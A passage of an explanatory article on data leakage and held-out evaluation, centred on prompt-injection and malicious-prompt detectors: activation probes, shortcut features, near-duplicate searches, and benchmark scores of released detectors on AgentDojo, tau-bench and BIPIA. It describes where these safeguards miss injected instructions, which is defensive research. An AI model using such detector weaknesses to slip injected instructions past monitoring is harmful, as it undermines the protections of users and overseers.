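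| Balance the labels | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Set the 22 identified shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None came close to closing the gap. Fomin did not tune them exhaustively, so better settings might help some of them, but the results agree with what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for images.

Deleting the 16 directions that predict the dataset was the most informative attempt. Deleting 16 random directions changed the result by only 0.02 points, so the dataset-predicting ones must also help to detect attacks. Deleting those raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one collection of email attacks and lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Most of the datasets in this benchmark have only one label, so no procedure can delete all the information about the dataset while keeping all the information about the label.

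### Adding an instruction to the prompt

In a later attempt, from October 2026, David and Fomin changed what the probe reads by adding an instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify that message. They tested this on 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and held out each dataset in turn. The table gives averages over those nine for an instruction that names the classes "malicious" and "benign".

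| Language model | AUC without | AUC with | Detection at 1% false alarms without | Detection at 1% false alarms with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897 | 0.936 | 31% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 | 0.947 | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917 | 0.949 | 18% | 42% |

AUC rose in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. Part of the gain may come from reading the activations at a later token, since even an irrelevant sentence about the ocean added 1.3 points on Gemma. The classification instructions did better than a neutral instruction to read the message carefully in 38 of 52 comparisons.

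The detection rates are less encouraging than the AUCs. Even the best version missed about half of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, and on Gemma it caught only 3.8% of those in Mosscap. On Llama, calling the classes "A" and "B" raised the average AUC by 3.6 points but lowered the detection rate by 8.4 points. David and Fomin present the method as a better way to rank prompts and don't claim that it eliminates the gap Fomin measured.

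### Datasets with only one label

A dataset with only malicious or only benign prompts has no AUC of its own, because there are no malicious-benign pairs to rank. In the 29-dataset study by David and colleagues, only seven datasets had both labels. For the other 22, the score is the share of malicious prompts detected or benign prompts passed at a fixed threshold. A probe that flagged everything would score 100% on the malicious datasets and 0% on the benign ones.

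Pooling the scores from all rounds into one AUC avoids this problem but, as in leave-one-out, compares scores from different classifiers. Suppose the benign prompts in one held-out dataset score 0.1 and the malicious ones 0.3, while those in another score 0.6 and 0.8. Each dataset has an AUC of 1. If all four groups are the same size, the pooled AUC is 0.75, because the first dataset's malicious prompts score below the second's benign ones.

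David and colleagues calculated both versions on their seven mixed datasets.

| Probe design | Mean of separate AUCs | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token of the message | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| Small neural network, all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 |
| Attention, which learns how much each token counts | 0.918 | 0.810 |
| MultiMax, which uses the highest-scoring tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 |

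The attention probe ranks first by the mean and third by the pooled figure. For the linear probes the two figures differ by less than 2 points, so pooling probably explains little of the 8.4-point gap that Fomin found with a similar probe. Score drift can still hurt a real detector, which must use one threshold for all its traffic. In Fomin's study the best threshold was 0.01 for some held-out datasets and 0.73 for another.

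David and Fomin compare each dataset's malicious prompts with one shared pool of benign prompts, so they can compute an AUC even for a dataset that has only malicious prompts. The scores still come from different rounds, so David and Fomin rely more on the differences between instructions than on the AUCs themselves. This comparison also can't show whether a probe separates attacks from harmless prompts of the same style.

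Holding out a dataset whose prompts all have the same label also reduces that label's share of the training set, as happens in leave-one-out evaluation. In Fomin's data, holding out Mosscap lowers the share of malicious prompts from 47% to 41%, and holding out the harmless Dolly collection raises it to about 52%. Fomin weighted the labels to count equally in training, which restores the overall balance but can't replace the missing kind of prompt.

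When David and colleagues held out APIGen-MT, a collection of harmless conversations in which an agent uses software tools, all five probe designs they tested wrongly flagged at least 97% of it. The probes may have learned to treat the format itself as a sign of an attack, because the training data still included two collections of attacks on tool-using agents, which are at least 99% malicious. The low score shows that the probes would fail on such conversations without harmless examples of them in training. It is much weaker evidence about the final probe, which also trains on APIGen-MT.

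### Choosing a layer by the held-out score

Fomin picked the layer and token position for each language model by overall accuracy on the held-out datasets. For Llama, the choice was the last layer, a conventional default. It scored 81.8%, compared with 82.3% for the best configuration and 71.6% for the worst. For the other models, the reported results are the scores of the best configuration. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call choosing settings on the test domain "oracle" selection and don't consider it a valid way to compare methods.

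This bias works against Fomin's conclusion, because choosing the best layer can only raise the held-out scores. The true gaps are, if anything, larger than the reported ones. The same practice would be more serious in a study that used the held-out score as evidence that its new detector worked.

The remedy is nested selection with families held out in both loops. For each held-out dataset, an inner loop chooses the layer by holding out the remaining datasets one at a time. Baygin and colleagues warn that an inner loop that splits items at random can pick settings that are good at recognising families, even when the outer score is free of leakage.

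A simpler method is to set aside fixed test datasets. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, kept three datasets out of feature design, model choice and threshold setting. Fine-tuned language models did best on familiar data and on the first test dataset, but a simple classifier based on word counts was competitive on the second, where the harmless prompts contain alarming words. Testing on only one held-out dataset would have given a misleading ranking of the detectors.

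### Families that resemble one another

Holding out a family removes all its members from training, but very similar data may remain under another name. Akinrele and Gowda's first test collection takes its attacks from HarmBench, while their training data include AdvBench. Fomin found that these two datasets produce similar activations in a language model. Holding out one at a time gave an average accuracy of 71.1% on harmful requests, and holding out both gave 44.6%.

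The second test removed closely related prompts from the probe's training data, along with every dataset devoted to direct harmful requests. Either change could have contributed to that drop, since the probe faced a new type of attack as well as a new source. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, holding out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one point.

Two datasets may be largely the same. David and colleagues list the same repository as the source of two collections of programming tasks, Code Exercise and Python-Alpaca. Unless the listing is a mistake, holding out one could leave copies of its prompts in the other. All five probe designs classified at least 99% of each collection correctly.

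Datasets from different sources can also contain the same artefact. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) describes a probe that detects whether a moral question is framed in terms of rules or consequences. When each of four sources was held out in turn, the probe's accuracy was at least 0.90 on three of them. On questions rewritten to avoid the templates' wording, it fell to 0.594, while a hand-written list of keywords scored 0.750. The reported scores on the rewritten questions are all multiples of 1/32 after rounding, so there may have been only 32 questions, too few to distinguish 0.594 reliably from guessing. The sources probably used similar framing phrases, so holding out one left those phrases in the other three.

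A high score with families held out is good evidence of generalisation only if the families differ in the ways that future cases will. Ten sets of prompts written by the same language model from similar instructions are closer to one family than to ten. Fomin recommends choosing datasets that differ in attack type and formatting, and using the dataset-naming classifier as a check.

### How many families are enough

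A benchmark with few families gives wide confidence intervals, however many items each family contains. For example, suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time on a benchmark of 50 items in ten families of five. The results below combine the earlier formula for effective sample size with the Wilson interval.

| Correlation between siblings' outcomes | Effective number of items | 95% interval |
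|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 56% to 93% |
| 1 | 10 | 49% to 94% |

In the last row, siblings always succeed or fail together, so the 50 items provide only as much information as ten. The classifier was right on eight families and wrong on two, which is compatible with a true accuracy close to 50%. Even this interval assumes that the families are independent and ignores the extra correlation from shared training data.

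Published confidence intervals often ignore families. Fomin gives an interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the AUC of 0.912, calculated as if all 105,000 prompts were independent. That interval describes uncertainty about these particular datasets. For a claim about new datasets, the sample size is 17, the number of datasets. The probe's accuracy averages 80.6% across them, weighted equally, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Treating the datasets as a random sample gives an interval of roughly 72% to 89% for the average, and accuracy on any single new dataset could fall well outside it.

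A developer who doesn't know the correlation can resample whole families. Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) resampled people in the same way in *Beyond the Fold*, a study of software that recognises movements of particular facial muscles, using 1,000 bootstrap rounds for each held-out dataset. With only a handful of families, though, resampling is unreliable, and printing every family's score is more useful.

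Hinduja and colleagues also measured how much scores vary when only the assignment of people to folds changes. In one widely used dataset, the F1 score for a single muscle movement in a single fold typically varied by 0.065 in either direction. They compare this with the gap in average F1 between the best and worst published methods on that dataset, which is only 0.041. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because an average over 12 movements and several folds varies less than the score for one movement in one fold. Even so, a gain of 0.01 over another method is weak evidence of progress.

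When researchers held out each of five datasets in turn, AUC was much steadier than F1. For one movement, AUC fell by an average of 0.071 and F1 by 0.472. F1 fell more partly because the movement was common in some datasets and rare in others, while the threshold stayed fixed. Holding out whole datasets means the result doesn't depend on how people happen to be assigned to folds, but it still depends on which five datasets the researchers included.

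### When known families will return

Some researchers object that holding out whole families is too pessimistic, because real traffic often includes familiar kinds of cases. A spam filter, for example, will receive many messages from campaigns it was trained on. Baygin and colleagues likewise consider it reasonable to test a classifier on the hospitals it was trained on if it will only be used there.

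The objection is right about such uses. If a share $q$ of future cases will come from known families, and the classifier is right on a proportion $a_{\text{known}}$ of those and $a_{\text{new}}$ of the rest, its accuracy will be

$$q\,a_{\text{known}}+(1-q)\,a_{\text{new}}.$$

The hypothetical detector in the earlier example was right on about 96.5% of prompts from known templates and 65% of those from new ones. If half of the traffic came from known templates, its accuracy would be about 81%; if only a tenth did, about 68%. A developer who reports only a random-split score implicitly assumes that future traffic will have the same share of known families as the benchmark. Reporting both accuracies lets readers apply their own estimate of $q$ instead.

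For attack detectors, $q$ is hard to estimate and unlikely to stay constant, because attackers can switch to unfamiliar wording once a detector starts to block them. Fomin notes that holding out datasets doesn't measure this adaptation either, since the held-out attacks were not written to evade the probe.

The method can also underestimate accuracy on new families, because each round trains on fewer families than the final classifier does. The loss is usually small with 17 datasets, but with four, each round loses a quarter of the sources. If one of the four is the only source of some type of attack, its held-out score measures a detector that was never trained on that type. Holding out part of each source, such as half of its templates, would show how well the detector handles new examples of a familiar attack.

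Fomin points out that the gap is too small when the datasets were made in similar ways, and that the held-out score can still be too high or too low when they don't resemble real traffic. A team with even a modest sample of labelled deployment traffic can check for these errors by comparing accuracy on that sample with accuracy on each held-out dataset.

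## Checking benchmarks and released classifiers for leakage

Developers can hold out whole families only if they know which items are related, and many benchmarks don't record this. A released classifier's training data may also include parts of the benchmark that an outsider later uses to score it. The six checks below can expose much of this leakage, beginning with the one that takes the least work.

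| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Copies that differ only in case, spacing or encoding | Any change of wording |
| Near-duplicate search | Lightly edited copies | Paraphrases and translations |
| Merging linked items into groups | Chains of related items | Links that nobody recorded or found |
| Shuffled labels | Recognition of families, and labels used in data preparation | Shortcuts, and features computed earlier from the true labels |
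| Item-level against grouped scores | How much known groups raise the score | The effect of unknown groups |
| Data collected by others | Artefacts that run through all the developer's own data | Artefacts that both collections share |

### Exact copies

An evaluator first removes trivial differences between texts and then looks for identical ones. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which presents a safety filter for text and images, describes a typical procedure. The procedure converts equivalent Unicode characters to one form, ignores case and collapses repeated spaces. A second search finds any 13 consecutive tokens that a training item and a test item share. This can find a copied sentence inside a longer text, but it can't match prompts shorter than 13 tokens. The paper reports no exact text matches between its training data and nine benchmarks, including XSTest.

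A match is strong evidence of copying, but finding no matches is only weak evidence that a benchmark is independent of the training data. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), developers audited their own detector and found a 27.1% overlap between its training data and a Russian set of prompt injections. The English version of the same items had an overlap of 0.07%, because translation changes every word.

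### Near-duplicates

To find lightly edited copies, programs break each text into shingles, which are short runs of consecutive words or characters. With shingles of two words, "open a locked shed" and "open a locked boat" have three shingles each. They share "open a" and "a locked", and there are four different shingles in total. The Jaccard similarity of two sets of shingles is the number they share divided by the total number of different ones:

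$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{2}{4}=0.5.$$

MinHash estimates this figure quickly. It puts all the shingles in a random order and, for each text, keeps only the shingle that comes first in that order. The table shows two such orders.

| Shingle | Found in | Place in order 1 | Place in order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| open a | both prompts | 2 | 3 |
| a locked | both prompts | 1 | 4 |
| locked shed | first prompt | 4 | 1 |
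| locked boat | second prompt | 3 | 2 |

In order 1 both prompts keep "a locked", so they match. In order 2 the first keeps "locked shed" and the second keeps "locked boat", so they don't match. The prompts match whenever the first shingle in the whole list is one they share. The probability of this equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matches over many random orders estimates that similarity. With 400 orders, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points.

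A developer can directly compare every pair of items in a benchmark of 200, because there are only 19,900 pairs. A training set of 100,000 items has about five billion, so programs sort the items into buckets by the shingles they kept and compare only items in the same bucket.

Exact matching can miss near-duplicate questions. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous capabilities, compared 200 test questions using shingles (overlapping sequences) of eight characters. No two questions were identical after normalisation, but 38 were redundant at a similarity of 0.8. All 38 came from one source, whose 66 questions formed only 28 groups.

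The paper concludes that the test has 162 separate questions and that confidence intervals based on 200 questions are too narrow by a factor of 1.11. This correction may be much too small, because the largest groups contain 12, 9 and 7 questions and every question counts equally in the average. If the questions in a group always gave the same result, the 200 questions would give as much information as about 82 independent ones, and the factor would be 1.56.

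Any cut-off will miss some near-duplicates and wrongly flag some distinct texts. In *GATE AI*, a preprint about their own company's detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) describe a search that uses five-character shingles and a cut-off of about 0.8. Two fillings of the locked-things template in the invented benchmark, one with "shed" and one with "boat", have a similarity of 0.74 on this measure, so the search would miss them.

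A lower cut-off would catch these siblings but would also flag unrelated items. *Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents* (2026) examined all 51 pairs of images that a similarity search had flagged and found no real duplicates. The developers of HiveTraceGuard-Pro tried a stricter rule for near matches and found that it removed too many harmless Russian examples that only shared a topic with other items. A person should therefore check a sample of the flagged pairs before anyone deletes them.

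### From pairs to groups

Similar pairs need to be merged into groups, because they can form chains. If item A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong in one group, even if the similarity between A and C is below the cut-off. Goehausen and Sousa merge items this way if they are near-duplicates or come from the same parent prompt, then put each merged group into a single fold.

A developer should also add every recorded link, such as a shared template or author. In the invented benchmark, the team's list of templates would join the "shed" and "boat" prompts that the search missed. A few weak links could join most of a benchmark into one enormous group, which may leave too few groups to split. The developer would then need to inspect the links.

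Groups can also extend across datasets. The paper on *bioLeak*, the software for detecting leakage, includes a case study on predicting three-year survival from gene activity, using 2,015 tumour samples from 14 studies of ovarian cancer. Each round held out a whole study, but a search still found 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples split between the training and test sets, so the two samples in each pair must come from different studies.

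The paper suggests that these pairs are repeat measurements or the same patients appearing in several studies, but it didn't confirm this. Each patient sample appears in about 21 pairs on average, which is far too many for repeat patients alone. The search used cosine similarity, which compares the overall pattern of two lists of numbers, with a cut-off of 0.995, so many of the pairs may be tumours with similar gene activity. The paper also states that the pairs don't raise the score when whole studies are held out, but it reports no test of this.

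Matching patient identifiers are firmer evidence that datasets overlap. *Patient overlap, cohort-relative scaling, and biological context in cross-cohort evaluation* dropped a public breast cancer dataset as an independent test because 58 of its 68 eligible patients had identifiers that also appeared in another of the study's datasets.

### Leakage in a drug-discovery benchmark

Careful design doesn't always prevent leakage. The creators of LIT-PCBA, a widely used benchmark for predicting which molecules act on a given protein, split the data with a method intended to reduce this kind of bias. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (Huang, Knight and Naprienko, 2025) reports that 2,491 inactive molecules appear in both the training and validation sets, if molecules that differ only in the spatial arrangement of their atoms are counted as the same. For one of the 15 targets,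 ALDH1, it also reports 323 pairs of active molecules, one from each set, with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.6.

They then ranked each validation molecule by its similarity to the closest active molecule in the training set, a method that involves no learning. They measured how many times more active molecules the top 1% of the ranking contained than a random 1% would. The median over the 15 targets was 4.15, the same as for two published deep-learning models.

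That exact agreement is partly luck. All three medians come from the same target, MTORC1, where each method placed one of 24 active molecules in the top 1%. The means are more informative: 4.35 for the simple method, and 4.66 and 5.21 for the published models.

The overlaps that Huang and colleagues counted probably explain only part of the simple method's success. Less than 0.4% of the inactive molecules in the validation sets were shared, and there were only about 30 close pairs of active molecules outside ALDH1. Looser similarities may account for the rest. Finding molecules that resemble known drugs can be useful, but if looking up the nearest known molecule does almost as well as the published models, the models' scores are weak evidence that they have learned more than molecular similarity.

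Huang and colleagues chose not to publish a corrected version. Deleting exact copies would be easy, but they concluded that removing the similar molecules would require new splits, large deletions and possibly new data. Developers can make the same comparison on any benchmark with little effort, by running a nearest-neighbour classifier alongside their own and checking how much better their own performs.

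### Shuffled labels

The next check tests whether the procedure scores well when there is nothing to learn. The evaluator shuffles labels between whole groups, as described earlier for medical records, and reruns the entire procedure, including feature selection. Shuffling the labels of individual items would hide leakage, because siblings would no longer share a label and recognising a sibling would no longer help the classifier predict it.

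*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* demonstrates the test on simulated records from 20 people, with features that contained no information about disease. A random forest had an AUC of 0.80 when records were split at random and 0.57 when whole people were held out. Over 10,000 shuffles of the labels with random splits, the median AUC was 0.77, and about 30% of the shuffles did at least as well as the true labels. The 0.80 was therefore no evidence that the forest could recognise disease. When the simulation included an effect of disease, the AUC rose to 0.97 and none of the shuffles matched it.

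A more direct test is to train a classifier to predict which group each sample came from. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, researchers trained classifiers to identify individual participants from their movements. With random splits, the classifiers were 100% accurate. The researchers then shuffled the diagnoses by participant and confirmed that recognising individuals was raising the accuracy of autism classification.

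*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* points out that the group shuffle works only if all the items in a group have the same label. It therefore doesn't suit opposite-label pairs like those in XSTest. It could be adapted by swapping the labels within randomly chosen pairs. A classifier that recognises a held-out item's partner would then score below chance in leave-one-out evaluation, because the partner has the opposite label.

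Shuffled-label tests that don't retrain the classifier are nearly useless for finding leakage. The routine version that Goehausen and Sousa describe compares a detector's existing predictions with shuffled labels. The score will be close to chance because the shuffled labels have no connection with the predictions, so even a detector that had memorised every test item would pass. They mention a version with retraining but don't run it as part of the routine check.

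*bioLeak* retrains the classifier by default, but its main simulations use fixed predictions to save time. In simulated datasets with a real signal and no leakage, this faster test gave a significant result 84% of the time. A significant result here means that the predictions are related to the labels, which is also true of a classifier that learned a real signal without leakage.

Even with retraining, shuffling the labels can't reveal a shortcut, because it also breaks the link between the artefact and the label. Partial-input tests and classifiers that predict the source dataset are better suited to finding shortcuts. Shuffling also misses a feature computed beforehand from the true labels, unless the feature is recomputed from the shuffled labels. The bioLeak case study planted such a feature, made from the outcome plus random noise. A scan of single features missed it because its association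 with the outcome was 0.54, below the cut-off of 0.9. A joint test of all the features distinguished the contaminated dataset from the clean one.

### Item-level and grouped scores

To measure the effect of siblings, the evaluator runs cross-validation twice, once with items split at random and once with each group of siblings kept in a single fold. Everything else should stay the same. Goehausen and Sousa use the same model, features and threshold method for both runs, and they keep the proportion of positives similar in every fold. An earlier version of their check didn't balance the labels, so part of the gap between the two scores could have come from uneven folds. They point out that the comparison is uninformative if every group contains only one item.

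The ovarian cancer study shows why it's important to change one thing at a time. Its most careful version had an AUC of 0.610, and its deliberately leaky version had an AUC of 0.810. Splitting samples at random instead of by study accounted for only 0.035 of the difference. Planted features accounted for 0.093, and dropping a gene-selection step, which isn't leakage, accounted for 0.072. Making the changes in a different order could give different amounts.

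The dispute over medical classifiers mentioned earlier was about how to interpret a gap between random and grouped scores. Little and colleagues argue in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* that holding out whole people can make the training and test data systematically different. If people vary a lot, a classifier may fail on a new person because it has seen too few similar people, and the grouped score may then understate what a larger training set would achieve. The group shuffle helps interpret the gap because it measures recognition directly. In the simulation with 20 people, recognition alone produced an AUC of 0.77, nearly as high as the original score.

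An outsider usually can't retrain a released classifier, but can remove overlapping items from the test set. In the HiveTraceGuard-Pro audit, 21.3% of the 1,964 test prompts in the Aegis-2.0 benchmark overlapped with the training data. Removing 199 exact matches changed the F1 score from 0.8229 to 0.8230, so those matches evidently made little difference. About 220 prompts with looser overlaps remained in the test set.

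### Data collected by others

The strongest check is to test the classifier on items that other people collected independently. This can expose an artefact that runs through all the developer's own data, which no regrouping of those data can do. The developer must not have used the new items to make any choices, and should search them for overlaps with the training data before testing. Two public datasets can contain mostly the same patients, as the breast cancer example shows.

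In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen released prompt-injection detectors on data from AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate AI agents that use software tools, while BIPIA contains emails, tables and programming questions with injected instructions. For the two agent benchmarks, Liu ran each task's correct tool calls without a language model, first in a clean environment and then in one containing attacks. The clean outputs were certain to be harmless, and any output that changed in the second run contained an injection.

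The table shows the detection rate at 1% false alarms for six of the detectors.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |

Of the fifteen detectors, PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. The rank correlation between these two benchmarks across all the detectors was 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Even the two agent benchmarks had a rank correlation of only 0.28.

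PIGuard still distinguished AgentDojo's injections from its harmless outputs better than chance, with an AUC of 0.83. At its default threshold, it caught 73.1% of the injections but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. Some of those harmless outputs scored so high that a threshold strict enough to limit false alarms to 1% missed almost every attack.

False alarms were more consistent between the agent benchmarks than detection was, with a rank correlation of 0.67. They are also easy to measure, because a team needs only harmless outputs from its own agent. At the default threshold, PIGuard wrongly flagged 29.5% of clean AgentDojo outputs. If the agent had stopped at every alarm, 59.8% of the tasks would have failed.

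### What PIGuard had trained on

PIGuard's training data is public, so Liu could search it. It contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including complete emails, tables and programming answers. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks and 6 of the 50 code attacks from the training half, but none from the test half. Liu also found 31% of BIPIA's clean emails and 22% of its clean programming material.

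Training on a benchmark's training half is normal practice, and the main scores use only attacks from the test half. Adding the training-half attacks raised PIGuard's detection rate only from 95.1% to 97.9%, so almost all of its advantage remains when exact copies of training attacks are excluded. However, the unseen attacks came from the same benchmark creators and appeared in the same kinds of emails, tables and code, some of which were also in PIGuard's training data. The 95.1% is therefore a reasonable estimate of its detection rate on new BIPIA-style attacks, but a poor estimate of how well it handles other inputs.

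A second comparison tested whether training on an attack's text was enough to improve detection. The τ-bench test used 62 attack texts from another benchmark, InjecAgent. PIGuard's training data included 53 of them, but only in short prompts, never inside tool output. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the tool outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. There is no sign of a large benefit, but nine attacks are too few to rule out a small one.

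Horizon-Labs ranked first on both agent benchmarks. Liu searched five public sources of Horizon-Labs' training data for attack texts or templates from the three benchmarks and from InjecAgent, and found none. The sources do contain instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, so they resemble what an agent reads. Liu concludes that detectors do well on inputs whose form resembles their training data, and that familiar attack wording matters less.

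The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. The detectors also differ in size, age and underlying model, and nobody retrained one detector on different kinds of input to isolate the effect. Sheltron is a partial counterexample, because it was also trained on agent-style data, according to its documentation, but caught only 20.1% of the attacks on AgentDojo.

### Training data that nobody can search

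Liu's searches could detect only word-for-word copies. They would have missed paraphrases and new attacks from the same templates, so the real overlap could be larger. Most detectors couldn't be checked even this way, because enough information about training data was public only for PIGuard and Horizon-Labs. Wolf Defender's documentation reports results on a test derived from AgentDojo, but the model's training data aren't public, so its high AgentDojo score is harder to interpret.

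Many detectors also start from a pretrained language model, and outsiders usually can't search its pretraining data. Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that this data includes widely used public injection datasets in the case of modern models. Grouping items can't remove this exposure, and neither can retraining the final classifier. The bioLeak paper similarly says that its software can't reconstruct a relationship between items if nobody recorded it.

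Dates can sometimes rule out leakage. Liu also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, by asking it whether each tool output was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The model's training data end in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo's release, so it can't have memorised the benchmark. It caught 55.3% of the AgentDojo attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, although the 95% interval runs from 27% to 75%. The same check works for any classifier whose developer discloses when its training data end, including any data added after pretraining.
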